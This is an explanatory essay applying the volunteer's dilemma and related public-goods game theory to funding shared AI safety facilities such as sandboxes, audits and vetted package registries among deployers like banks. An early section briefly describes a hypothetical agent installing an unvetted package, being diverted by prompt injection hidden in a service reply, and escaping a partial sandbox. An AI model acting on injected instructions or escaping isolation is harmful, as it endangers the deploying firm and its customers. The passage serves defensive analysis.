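# Shared safety infrastructure among AI deployers as a volunteer's dilemma

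## What deployers share and why each waits for another to pay

Shared safety infrastructure means facilities that make AI safer to use for many organisations at once. The main examples are sandboxes, in which an AI system can run without reaching anything outside; audits, in which an outside party examines a system or the company behind it; and vetted registries, which are catalogues of software whose entries somebody has checked. Every organisation that uses AI gains when such a facility exists, but somebody has to pay for it, and a firm that doesn't pay may well benefit anyway. Game theorists call one version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma, in which a single costly contribution is enough for the whole group and each member would rather someone else made it.

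### A bank and its agent

A deployer is a company or public body that uses an AI system in its work or products, whether or not it built the underlying model. The company that built the model is its developer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company can be both a deployer and a provider.

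Large banks are a fair example of current deployment. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) described "digital employees" at BNY that have their own logins and a human manager who checks their work. It also described a Goldman Sachs project with the developer Anthropic to automate transaction accounting and client vetting. Morgan Stanley is opening two stock-plan platforms to agents that its corporate clients build. In a June 2026 KPMG survey, 51% of banks were piloting agents.

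"Agent" has a fairly settled meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines it as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards a goal, adapt over a task of many steps and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using the web. The statement had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities.

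Suppose a bank gives such an agent the nightly job of matching payments against its ledger. One night a partner bank sends its records in an unfamiliar format. The agent finds a software package that reads the format, installs it from a public catalogue, and then calls an outside currency service to convert the amounts. No employee chose the package or the service. The package may contain malicious code, and the currency service's reply may contain hidden instructions that divert the agent from its job, an attack known as prompt injection. The bank may also be exposed even if nothing malfunctions. Galletti (2026) warned in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent taking an unexpected step towards its assigned goal can open vulnerabilities that staff struggle to spot in real time, and that these can compound as the agent keeps working inside the bank's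 systems.

A sandbox limits how far any of this can spread. It is an isolated computing environment, and the isolation has to cover both files and the network: the first keeps the agent from altering system files, the second keeps it from sending data out. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's work on its coding agent, explain why one without the other is not enough. A compromised agent can use the open route to escape through the closed one. They also relay a warning from Huawei Cloud about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, which without isolation runs with the user's own permissions directly on the host machine, so that an attacker who takes over the agent takes over the machine. (The AI Act uses the word differently. Its "AI regulatory sandbox" is a programme in which a public authority lets providers develop and test a system under supervision for a limited time. Here a sandbox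 is always a computing environment.)

An audit helps the bank check whether the model or agent it has bought behaves as the seller claims, which it can hardly do alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data and internal test results. It defines an audit broadly as a formal review, by insiders or outsiders, of a model's performance and impacts or of an organisation's compliance with standards and policies. A narrower definition, an examination by an outside party against stated criteria, is more useful for shared infrastructure because a bank's internal review normally stays inside the bank.

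A vetted registry works at an earlier stage. Its operator checks packages, agent tools or whole agents before or after listing them, and the bank can then forbid its agent to install anything from elsewhere. The Singapore Consensus describes a related official plan in a 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which calls for a central registration platform for looking up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certification. Registration alone is not vetting. If nobody checks the declarations, the bank can learn who made an agent but little about whether to trust it.

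### Why the same work would serve a rival

Hardly any of this is specific to one bank. If a second bank's agent installs packages from the same catalogue, one inspection of a bad package protects both. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, points out that a few models underpin applications in finance, healthcare, education and other fields, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Goldman Sachs works with Anthropic, and JPMorgan, according to Almazora, has described investment agents that run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If two such banks shared a model, an auditor who found a serious fault in it would help both.

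Competitors have cooperated on safety before. The Singapore Consensus cites the precedent of Boeing and Airbus, which share aviation safety information and standards. Bengio and colleagues use the term "areas of mutual interest" for such work, where sharing gives away little competitive advantage. Although a bank might gain a few customers from a rival's mishap, a handful of notorious incidents can put the public off a technology altogether, which hurts every bank.

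The overlap has limits. Test results for an agent can depend heavily on its tools, memory and other configuration, so an audit of one bank's finished agent is less useful to a second bank than an audit of the model they both use. A sandbox running on a bank's own servers protects only that bank, though others can reuse the software and the tested settings.

Banks are not the only parties who might pay. The Singapore Consensus advises agent developers to limit an agent's permissions to the task, deployers to adapt those limits to their own operations, and cloud platforms to provide the isolated environments. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure. This division of labour is sensible, but it also means that a bank deciding whether to fund a shared facility can see that its suppliers, as well as other banks, could fund it instead.

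### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Economists classify goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether non-payers can be kept out. One party can use a public good or a club good without leaving less for others. Non-payers can be kept out of a club good, but not easily out of a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) gives a stable climate as an example of a public good, and satellite networks and academic journals as examples of club goods. The paper's other two classes, private goods and common goods, are depleted by use. Non-payers can be kept out of private goods, such as an oil reserve, but not easily out of common goods, such as ocean fish stocks.

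The same audit report is a public good if anyone can download it and a club good if only subscribers can. A registry operator can likewise publish its list of safe packages or sell access to it. The supplier therefore partly decides which kind of good a facility is. Restricting access makes it harder to free ride, which means enjoying a good that others paid for without contributing to it.

Blomquist and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that markets may supply too little safety because a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but cannot capture all of its benefits, and because each company may cut its own spending if it expects to benefit from what others spend. They add that safety knowledge often behaves like a public good, but the computing power, money and specialist staff that produce it do not, and some of the tools may be restricted or scarce.

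Bengio and colleagues also discuss market failures in the *International AI Safety Report*, but they emphasise a different one. A company has weak reasons to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or borne by third parties. This would be true even if there were only one company, whereas free riding requires at least two that care about the result. A bank that fears a malicious package in its own payment system has its own reason to want a registry. If the damage would fall mainly on strangers, the bank may not want the registry enough to pay for it under any circumstances, in which case the volunteer's dilemma doesn't describe its position.

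### The volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, each player decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. One volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, but only those who volunteer bear the burden. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann defined the game three decades before *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), which introduces it with the example of a commuter who passes a broken traffic signal and considers phoning the authorities. Hundreds of other drivers could make the same call. The commuter's effort is wasted if one of them does, but the signal stays broken if they all reason this way.

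In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) observed that a free rider does better than a volunteer, yet everybody loses if everybody free rides. He connected this outcome with the "diffusion of responsibility" that Darley and Latané (1968) had described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. In their experiment, students overheard what seemed to be another student's seizure over an intercom, and those who believed others were also listening were less likely to report it. Darley and Latané suggested that the presence of others spreads both the responsibility for helping and the blame for failing to help, and that a bystander who cannot see what the others are doing may conclude that "somebody else must be doing something."

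Each of these has a plausible counterpart among deployers. After an attack through a package that hundreds of firms had installed, it is hard to blame any one firm for not vetting it. A bank also cannot easily see whether a competitor's security team has already checked the package. The parallel is weaker in another respect, because the students sat alone in separate rooms and had minutes to act, while banks have months to act and can work through lawyers and trade associations. Diekmann thought the game has a definitive answer to how a rational player should act only when the players can talk freely, as deployers can.

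### How it differs from a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is more common in discussions of AI safety than the volunteer's dilemma. Blomquist and colleagues use it for rivalry between states, where each fears that while it invests in safety, its competitors will invest in offensive capabilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by holding back whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all contributed. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, and the volunteer's dilemma has none.

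*Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, includes three-player versions of both games, and their payoffs show the difference. In the volunteer's dilemma below, the facility is worth 4 points to each player, and a volunteer gives up 1.5 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 2 points, and a player who contributes gives up 0.6 points and adds 0.6 to the score of each of the other two.

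| Payoff to one player | No other contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma: volunteer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Volunteer's dilemma: hold back | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: contribute | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 0.6 by holding back, whatever the others do. In the volunteer's dilemma, it gains 1.5 by holding back if another firm volunteers and loses 2.5 if none does. A bank in the second position would fund the registry alone if it knew that no other firm would. It holds back because it doesn't know this and hopes that another firm will fund the registry.

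A remedy for a prisoner's dilemma has to include a reward or penalty that makes contributing worthwhile, because each player would hold back even if they knew the others' plans. In a volunteer's dilemma, it can be enough to settle who pays. If players don't randomize their choices, the stable outcomes are those with exactly one volunteer, but the game doesn't determine which player that is. Having two volunteers is wasteful because each bears the full cost of something that one could have supplied, which is roughly what happens when firms separately vet the same package. This analysis applies only if the facility is worth more to a single firm than it costs that firm to supply. A national audit body that no bank could justify on its own budget doesn't meet that condition.

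### A model to test

It is unsettled whether deployers are in a volunteer's dilemma, and the evidence for the theory is too mixed to assume that they are. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that larger groups fall further short of supplying what they need. Similarly, in Diekmann's game, adding players makes each one less likely to volunteer and raises the chance that nobody does. According to the short review in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments tend to find that each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, but they typically don't find a higher chance that nobody volunteers.

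Large groups have also done better than Olson expected. More than 12,000 programmers have contributed unpaid code to the Linux operating system, and thousands of anonymous volunteers wrote Wikipedia. Bergstrom and colleagues explain such cases by differences in motive. Some people will help only if nobody else does, but others want to be the one who helps, and a large group needs only a few of those. A company might likewise want to be the one that pays for a registry if it wants the credit or has a product to sell alongside it. A search of the record therefore has to cover both facilities that went unfunded while every firm that needed them did nothing and firms that paid without waiting for others.

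## Testing whether a facility fits the volunteer's dilemma

How deployers' contributions combine largely determines which game they are in. Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), questioned economists' long-held assumption that contributions to a public good simply add up. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's distinctions to the reliability and security of computer systems.

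Varian uses city walls to explain three types of public good. If a single wall's strength depends on its builders' combined effort, the wall is a sum good. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, the wall is a weakest-link good, because the smallest effort decides the outcome. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its defence is a best-shot good. A fourth type, the threshold good, yields nothing until enough parties have contributed.

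Suppose five firms put 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 days of work into a shared defence, and each day that counts provides one unit of protection. The threshold good instead provides 20 units if at least four firms each contribute five days or more, and none otherwise.

| Type of good | What decides the level | Protection | If the 12-day firm adds 3 days | If the 2-day firm adds 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
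| Sum | Total of all contributions | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Best-shot | Largest contribution | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Weakest-link | Smallest contribution | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Threshold | Whether four firms give at least 5 days | 0 | 0 | 20 |

An audit of a model that all five firms use is close to a best-shot good, because four superficial audits add little to one thorough one. Reports of malicious packages are closer to a sum, since each firm may report a different package. If the firms' agents exchange data over connected systems, an attacker can get in through the least careful firm, which makes the defence a weakest-link good. A testing centre that cannot open without a minimum number of paying members is a threshold good. Real cases rarely fit these types exactly. For instance, a second audit often finds something the first one missed. Cornes (2007) treats these intermediate cases as "better shot" and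 "weaker link" goods, with Hirshleifer's best-shot and weakest-link goods at the extremes.

### How the type of good changes the incentive to pay

In Varian's model, each firm receives some value if the system works and pays a fixed price per unit of effort. It adds effort until another unit would cost more than the extra protection is worth. Suppose the chance of failure is e<sup>−x</sup>, where x is the level of protection. A firm acting alone then stops when the chance of failure equals its price per unit divided by the value it puts on a working system. A bank that would lose $10 million in a failure and pays $1 million per unit stops at 10%. A payments company would lose only $4 million, but it has specialist staff and pays $0.5 million per unit, so it stops at 12.5%.

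With a sum good, the bank does all the work, because at a 10% chance of failure the payments company already has more protection than it would pay for. If the two firms counted their losses together, the payments company would do all the work instead, because its costs are lower, and would continue until the chance of failure was 3.6%. Acting separately, the firms make too little effort, and the wrong firm makes it. Varian shows that the shortfall always occurs with a sum good, and that the wrong firm does the work whenever the firm with the most to gain per dollar isn't the one with the lowest costs.

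With a weakest-link good, the bank has no reason to make more effort than the payments company. At best, both stop at a 12.5% chance of failure, close to the 10.7% that would be ideal for the pair. But any lower level of effort, including none, is also stable if both firms choose it, since neither can improve matters alone. A shortfall here comes more from mistrust than from free riding. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on people and found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, as the theory predicts.

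With a best-shot good, either firm can end up as the sole supplier. Varian overlooks this by treating the best-shot good as equivalent to the sum good, with the bank paying in both. Suppose the payments company has already supplied its preferred level. With a sum good, the bank could add to it. With a best-shot good, the bank would have to pay about $2.3 million for a complete and slightly better facility, and it would leave things as they are because the improvement would be worth only $250,000 to it. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for the other, which is the volunteer's dilemma.

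### Four questions to ask about a facility

1. Is one supplier enough?
2. Does any single firm gain more than the whole cost?
3. Can non-payers be shut out?
4. Does the good need one payment or upkeep every year?

The answers to the first three identify the game.

| Is one supplier enough? | Firms that gain more than the whole cost | Can non-payers be shut out? | Game | What underprovision looks like |
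|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Two or more | No | Volunteer's dilemma | Every firm waits, or several pay for the same thing |
| Yes | One | No | Olson's "privileged" group | Usually none, though the facility may suit only the firm that paid |
| Yes, but only with pooled money | None | No | Threshold game | Nobody starts, for fear of wasting a contribution |
| No, contributions add up | None, even on its own contribution | No | Prisoner's dilemma | Firms contribute little or nothing |
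| No, every firm must do its part | Makes no difference | No | Weakest-link game | Everyone settles at the level of the least careful firm |
| Either | Makes no difference | Yes | Club good | The facility exists, but some firms stay outside |

**Is one supplier enough?** One supplier is enough if the others would be protected when one firm paid for the facility and the rest did nothing. It is better to ask this about each part of a facility than about the whole. One firm can write the software for a registry (a best-shot good), but checking thousands of packages may take the combined work of many (a sum good), and the registry protects connected systems only if every deployer stops its agents from installing packages from elsewhere (a weakest-link good).

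A facility fits the volunteer's dilemma only if one firm's payment is enough to create it. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies a game in which a facility exists only if a set number of players pay, and those who pay get no refund if too few do. If one payment is enough, a firm that was sure nobody else would pay would pay for the facility. If two or more are needed, the same firm would keep its money, because its payment alone would achieve nothing. It is then stable for no firm to pay, even when every firm wants the facility and knows that the others do too.

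**Does any single firm gain more than the whole cost?** A firm's gain is what it would itself save or earn, so benefits to its customers and rivals count only if it can charge for them. Suppose a registry costs $2 million and would save each of 40 banks $300,000. It is worth $12 million to the banks together, but no bank would fund it alone. Seven banks could split the cost and still come out ahead. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that such a subgroup has its own collective action problem, and that its members may resent the free riders outside it. Members who withdrew to punish those free riders would also hurt themselves.

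**Can non-payers be shut out?** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exclusion as a problem of technology rather than logic. Anyone with a television can watch an over-the-air broadcast, but a cable company can cut off viewers who don't pay. A registry operator can put its catalogue behind a login, but a plain list of bad packages is easy to copy. Where an operator can exclude non-payers cheaply and effectively, a bank gains nothing by waiting for a rival to pay, because it still couldn't use the facility. No single bank has to gain more than the whole cost either, since the 40 banks in the example could cover the $2 million with fees of $50,000 each. The firms that lose are those the fee keeps out, even though admitting one more might cost the operator almost nothing.

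**Does the good need one payment or yearly upkeep?** Suppose a registry costs $1 million to build and $600,000 a year to run, and saves any one bank $500,000 a year. A bank running it alone would lose $100,000 a year, so no bank would have a reason to keep it going single-handed after it opened, even though two years of savings would cover the construction cost. Underprovision would then mean a registry that still exists but whose checks are out of date, which is harder to notice than one that never opened.

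Even if a single bank gains more than the yearly cost, the banks face the same choice again each year, and repetition doesn't necessarily help. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, treats the upkeep of irrigation canals as a problem of this kind. It notes that in a repeated game a player may refuse to contribute for many rounds to build a reputation for being "tough", so that somebody else gives in.

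### Olson's large member

Mancur Olson was generally pessimistic about large groups, but he gave the best reason to expect no shortfall. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from providing the good even if it had to pay for everything. Suppose a registry costs $5 million, one very large bank would save $50 million by having it, and no other firm would save as much as $5 million. The large bank cannot expect anyone else to fund the registry alone, and if it holds back, it forgoes a net gain of $45 million. Hundreds of smaller firms may free ride, but their number does not affect the bank's decision.

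A second large firm is enough to change this outcome. The FAO chapter describes two fishermen who each earn 10 units but would earn only 2 if foreign trawlers entered their waters. Lobbying the government for protection costs 4, which they split if both take part. Either would pay the full 4 if he knew the other would not, but each prefers to leave it to the other. In the mixed equilibrium, both choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing them, and nobody lobbies one time in nine. Tossing a coin to decide who pays removes this risk. Olson's definition therefore covers both a group with one willing payer, where the facility should appear, and a group with several, which may be in a volunteer's dilemma.

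Once a second firm is willing to pay, the larger firm may also be able to leave the cost to it. If one firm can commit early and publicly to not paying, the other must either pay or go without. Varian finds that when efforts add up, having firms decide in turn never produces more reliability than having them decide at once, and can produce less. He advises letting the party with less to gain per dollar move first. That party will contribute nothing, but the keener one will then do all the work, up to the higher level it prefers. If the keener party moved first, it could hold back and leave the work to the other, which would do less. Someone canvassing banks for a registry would therefore do well to ask the least interested ones first.

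The largest firm also may not have the most at stake. In the FAO chapter's irrigation example, a rich landowner with many other assets can neglect the canal, while a poor farmer who lives off one irrigated plot has to maintain it. Likewise, a very large bank with its own security team may gain less from a shared registry than a small bank without one.

A firm that would gain from funding a facility alone may also refuse because it resents the others' free riding. *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2007) reports an experiment in which each member of a three-person group received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. Every contributed token paid 0.5 to each ordinary member. In some groups one member received 1.5 instead, and so always earned most by giving everything. These groups contributed 26 of their 60 tokens on average, against 13 in ordinary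 groups. The members who received 1.5 gave only 17 of their 20 tokens, and they tended to give less after the others had given little. This reduced the group's contributions far less than the ordinary members' free riding did. The benefit in the experiment depended on total contributions, so the result is weak evidence about a registry that one firm can supply for everybody. Resentment could do more harm there, because the others get nothing if that firm refuses to fund the registry.

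### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a trade association mistakes a weakest-link good for a volunteer's dilemma and pays its most capable member to improve its defences. In the five-firm example, the 12-day firm would add three days and protection would stay at 2. The money would do more good at the least careful firm. Recruiting more firms can lower protection, because a larger group is more likely to include one for which care is very expensive. The economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods pairs weakest-link goods with universal minimum standards, and *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) applies that classification to AI. Another remedy is for each firm to make a binding promise to match the lowest contribution, which *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) identifies as a way around the lack of trust.

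Liability rules can go wrong for the same reason. Varian shows that with a sum good, a court can make the firm with the lowest cost of prevention pay for everyone's losses, since that firm should do all the work anyway. If the court applied the same rule to a weakest-link good, the other firm would have no reason to take care because it could count on full compensation, and its neglect alone would bring the system down. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if its effort falls below a standard that the court sets.

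Mistaking a club good for a volunteer's dilemma wastes time. If an auditor can sell its reports to subscribers, the banks need a fee that covers the auditor's costs and that smaller firms can afford, not one bank willing to pay for everyone. The opposite mistake is to plan on subscriptions for something that any subscriber can pass on, such as a list of malicious packages. Firms would then wait for a copy, and the auditor or registry operator would again need a volunteer.

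## Calculating the chance that nobody supplies it

When a facility fits the volunteer's dilemma, three numbers give a first estimate of the chance that nobody supplies it: the number of firms, n; the benefit, b, that each firm gains if anyone supplies it; and the cost, c, that every supplier pays in full, where c is less than b.

Suppose ten deployers would each gain $2 million a year from a vetted registry that costs $1 million a year to run. The cost-benefit ratio r = c/b is then 0.5. Real deployers differ in size and can split the cost, which changes the numbers, but the shortfall is easiest to understand in this simple case.

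### Ten possible suppliers

As in any volunteer's dilemma, the stable outcomes without randomizing are those with exactly one supplier. The supplier's gain would fall from $1 million to zero if it withdrew, and each of the other nine deployers' gains would fall from $2 million to $1 million if it paid too. Any of the ten could be the supplier, so there are ten such equilibria. Each gives the group its largest possible joint gain, $19 million (ten benefits of $2 million, less one payment of $1 million).

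The difficulty is reaching one of these equilibria. In *ECO316*, a set of lecture slides on game theory, Osborne (2017) asks of the equilibrium in which player 1 acts, "who is player 1?" The ten firms are in identical positions, and each prefers the nine equilibria in which another firm pays. Unless they agree on a supplier, for instance by drawing lots, they could end up with no registry or several.

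### Deriving the mixed equilibrium

Game theorists usually look instead for an equilibrium in which identical firms behave identically. An outcome where all of them pay or none do isn't stable, so each must volunteer with some probability p between 0 and 1. Companies don't set their budgets at random, but p can also stand for how likely a firm's rivals think it is to pay.

A firm will leave its choice to chance only if paying and holding back are worth the same to it on average. Otherwise it would simply take the better option. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, derives p from this condition:

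1. A firm that pays gets b − c, whatever the others do.
2. A firm that holds back gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 firms pays. Each of those firms holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>. The firm's average gain is b(1 − (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>).
3. The two are equal when b − c = b(1 − (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>), which simplifies to (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup> = r.
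4. Each firm therefore volunteers with probability p = 1 − r<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>.
5. The facility fails to appear if all n firms hold back, which has probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = r<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>.

In the registry example, 1 − p is the ninth root of 0.5, or 0.926, so each firm volunteers with probability 0.074. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.46. Exactly one firm pays with probability 0.37, and two or more pay with probability 0.17.

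### Why adding firms makes failure likelier

The same formulas give the results for other group sizes and for a much cheaper registry that costs each supplier a tenth of its benefit.

| Number of firms | r = 0.5: each volunteers | r = 0.5: nobody does | r = 0.1: each volunteers | r = 0.1: nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
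| 100 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.10 |

Each firm volunteers less often in a larger group, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the group is also more likely to end up without a registry, even though more firms could pay for one. If ten firms each volunteered half the time, as each firm does in a group of two, the registry would fail to appear only once in 1,024 tries.

This happens because a firm is indifferent only if the chance that none of its rivals volunteers is exactly r (step 3). With r at 0.5, a single rival must volunteer half the time, while nine rivals must each volunteer 7.4% of the time. The rivals as a group are therefore equally reliable however many there are. But the registry fails only if the firm itself also holds back, so the overall chance of failure is r × (1 − p). The firm's own chance of volunteering reduces the risk from 0.5 to 0.25 in a pair, but only to 0.46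 in a group of ten.

Harrington (2001), in *A Simple Game-Theoretic Explanation for the Relationship between Group Size and Helping*, proves that the chance of failure rises with every added player but never reaches its limit, which in this game is r. In a group of two it is r<sup>2</sup>, so in any larger group it lies between r<sup>2</sup> and r. We can therefore estimate it roughly without knowing how many firms are interested. A facility that costs a tenth of what each firm gains has a 1% to 10% chance of not being supplied, and one that costs nine-tenths has an 81% to 90% chance. Lowering the cost to a supplier therefore matters much more than keeping the group small.

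Experiments typically haven't confirmed this effect of group size. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) points out that the calculation also assumes b and c stay the same as the group grows. A registry might well cost more to run for a hundred firms than for ten, because their agents would use more packages. It might also be more useful to each firm if the users reported bad packages to one another.

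Harrington's version of the game also allows for a player who wants to be the hero and gets an extra reward for being the only one to help. Suppose a sole supplier of the registry gained publicity worth $500,000. A firm would then be indifferent between paying and holding back if the chance that all its rivals hold back were 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the chance that none of the ten pays would fall from 0.46 to 0.36.

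### What the firms lose

In the mixed equilibrium, each of the ten firms gains $1 million on average, because each expects the same gain from holding back as from paying. Their expected joint gain is $10 million, compared with $19 million if they agree on one supplier. In general, the joint gain is n(b − c) without an agreement and nb − c with one, so the expected loss is (n − 1)c, or $9 million here. The firms would lose the same amount if all ten built their own registries, since nine would be unnecessary.

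Weesie and Franzen trace the loss to two sources, no supply and duplicate supply. In the example, there is a 46% chance that no firm supplies a registry. That outcome costs the firms $19 million, which adds $8.8 million to their average loss. Duplicate registries account for the other $0.2 million.

| Number of firms (r = 0.5) | Joint gain with an agreed supplier | Expected joint gain without one | Expected loss from no supply | Expected loss from duplicates |
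|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3 million | $2 million | $0.75 million | $0.25 million |
| 3 | $5 million | $3 million | $1.77 million | $0.23 million |
| 10 | $19 million | $10 million | $8.80 million | $0.20 million |
| 100 | $199 million | $100 million | $98.81 million | $0.19 million |

Duplication matters more when the facility is cheap and the group is small. If the registry cost $200,000 and only two firms wanted it, both would pay 81% of the time, and duplication would account for about four-fifths of the expected loss. With ten firms and the same cost, most of the expected loss would again come from nobody supplying the registry.

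The expected loss doesn't depend on b, so making the registry more valuable doesn't reduce the loss. If each of the ten firms gained $10 million from the $1 million registry, instead of $2 million, the chance of failure would fall from 0.46 to 0.08. But each failure would cost the group $99 million, and the expected loss would still be $9 million. A low chance of failure therefore doesn't show that an agreement would be worth little.

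The firms could do better without naming a supplier if most of them ruled themselves out. Kopányi-Peuker notes that the game has further equilibria in which some players never volunteer and the rest volunteer with a certain probability. If everyone knew that eight of the ten firms would never pay, the remaining two would act as if they were the only firms, and the chance that nobody paid would drop to 0.25. The two would still gain $1 million each on average, while the other eight would gain $1.5 million each, for a total of $14 million. But the firms would still have to settle which two remained, and each would prefer to be among the eight.

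Diekmann considered another solution, "superrationality", in which each player chooses the probability of paying that would be best if everybody chose the same one. For the ten firms this is 0.28, which gives a chance of failure under 4% and an expected joint gain of about $16.5 million. But a firm that expected the other nine to behave this way could gain $1.9 million on average by holding back, compared with $1 million by paying, so the solution is not an equilibrium, as Diekmann acknowledged.

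### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi doubted that rational players would use the mixed equilibrium in a game like this one. A firm that pays for the registry gets $1 million for certain. If it doesn't pay, and its rivals behave as the equilibrium requires, it has an equal chance of getting $2 million or nothing. Both choices average $1 million, so not paying adds risk without raising the expected return. The firm also has to trust the other nine to volunteer at the equilibrium rate, because if they volunteer slightly less often, paying becomes the better choice.

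Harsanyi called such games "unprofitable" because a player's equilibrium payoff is no higher than what the player can guarantee by choosing the option with the best worst case. He recommended that option, known as the maximin strategy. Weesie and Franzen note that in the volunteer's dilemma, this means every player should volunteer for certain. The game theorist Robert Aumann also doubted the equilibrium, writing of such games in 1985 that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted in Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026, *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*).

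This advice fails if everyone is known to follow it. The ten firms would build ten registries, and any firm that expected this could save $1 million by holding back. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) raises the further problem that an option nobody has a reason to use can change the maximin strategy. Suppose any firm could ruin the registry by flooding it with false reports, but would lose its own protection too. No firm would gain from this, but a supplier's worst case would now be a loss of $1 million, so the cautious choice would be to hold back.

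Neither theory reliably predicts behaviour. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) found that neither accounted for more than 53% of choices in either of the two games tested. Harrington also concedes that his model doesn't explain how players would arrive at the equilibrium behaviour. This is a particular problem for a new registry, because the firms have no earlier rounds to show them how often their rivals pay.

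The chance that nobody supplies the registry is 0.46 in the mixed equilibrium and zero if every firm follows Harsanyi's advice, but the expected joint gain is $10 million in both cases. Firms that follow Harsanyi's advice waste $9 million on duplicate registries. Firms in the mixed equilibrium lose the same amount on average, mostly because they sometimes end up with no registry. The case for agreeing on a supplier is therefore equally strong under either theory.

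A group could also contain both kinds of firm. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, models groups in which some players always assume the worst, and therefore always volunteer, while the rest maximise their average gain. Suppose each of the ten deployers independently has a one-in-five chance of being cautious, and all ten know these odds. For a firm that isn't cautious, the probability that at least one of its nine rivals is cautious is 0.87, which is high enough for it never to pay. The registry fails to appear only if none of the ten is cautious, which has a probability of 0.11.

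If each of ten firms has a one-in-twenty chance of being cautious, the chance that nobody pays stays at 0.46, because the other firms volunteer less often and offset the cautious ones. Cautious firms lower that chance only if their share exceeds the rate at which firms would volunteer in the ordinary mixed equilibrium, which is 7.4% for ten firms and 0.7% for a hundred. A small share of cautious firms can therefore reverse the effect of group size. If one firm in twenty is cautious, the chance that nobody pays is less than 0.01 among a hundred firms.

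## Adjusting the calculation for unequal firms, shared costs and waiting

The 0.46 chance that none of ten firms supplies a registry depends on the assumptions that the firms are identical, every supplier pays the full cost, one supplier is enough, and all the firms decide at once. Real deployers can depart from each of these. Splitting the cost nearly halves the chance of failure, while needing a second supplier can make failure certain.

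### Unequal firms

Suppose three firms would each gain $2 million a year from a registry. Firm A already has a security team and could run it for $0.6 million, while B and C would each have to spend $1 million. Their cost-benefit ratios are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, worked out the mixed equilibrium for such a group:

1. As before, firm i is indifferent if the chance that all its rivals hold back equals its own ratio, r<sub>i</sub>.
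2. Let q<sub>i</sub> be the chance that firm i holds back, and Q the chance that everyone does. Then Q = q<sub>i</sub> × r<sub>i</sub>, so q<sub>i</sub> = Q/r<sub>i</sub>.
3. Multiplying these chances together for all n firms gives Q = (r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub> × … × r<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>.

Here Q is 0.27. Firm A, which has the most to gain from paying, volunteers only 9% of the time, while B and C each volunteer 45% of the time. Diekmann illustrates how odd this is with three bystanders watching someone drown. Only one of them can swim, yet the theory predicts that the other two are more likely than the swimmer to jump in.

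This happens because each firm's probability of volunteering has to keep the other firms indifferent between paying and holding back. A would lose so much without a registry that it will hold back only if B and C are fairly reliable. B and C will pay only if they can't count on A. If A had even more to lose, B and C would volunteer more often and A would volunteer less often, contrary to what most people would expect.

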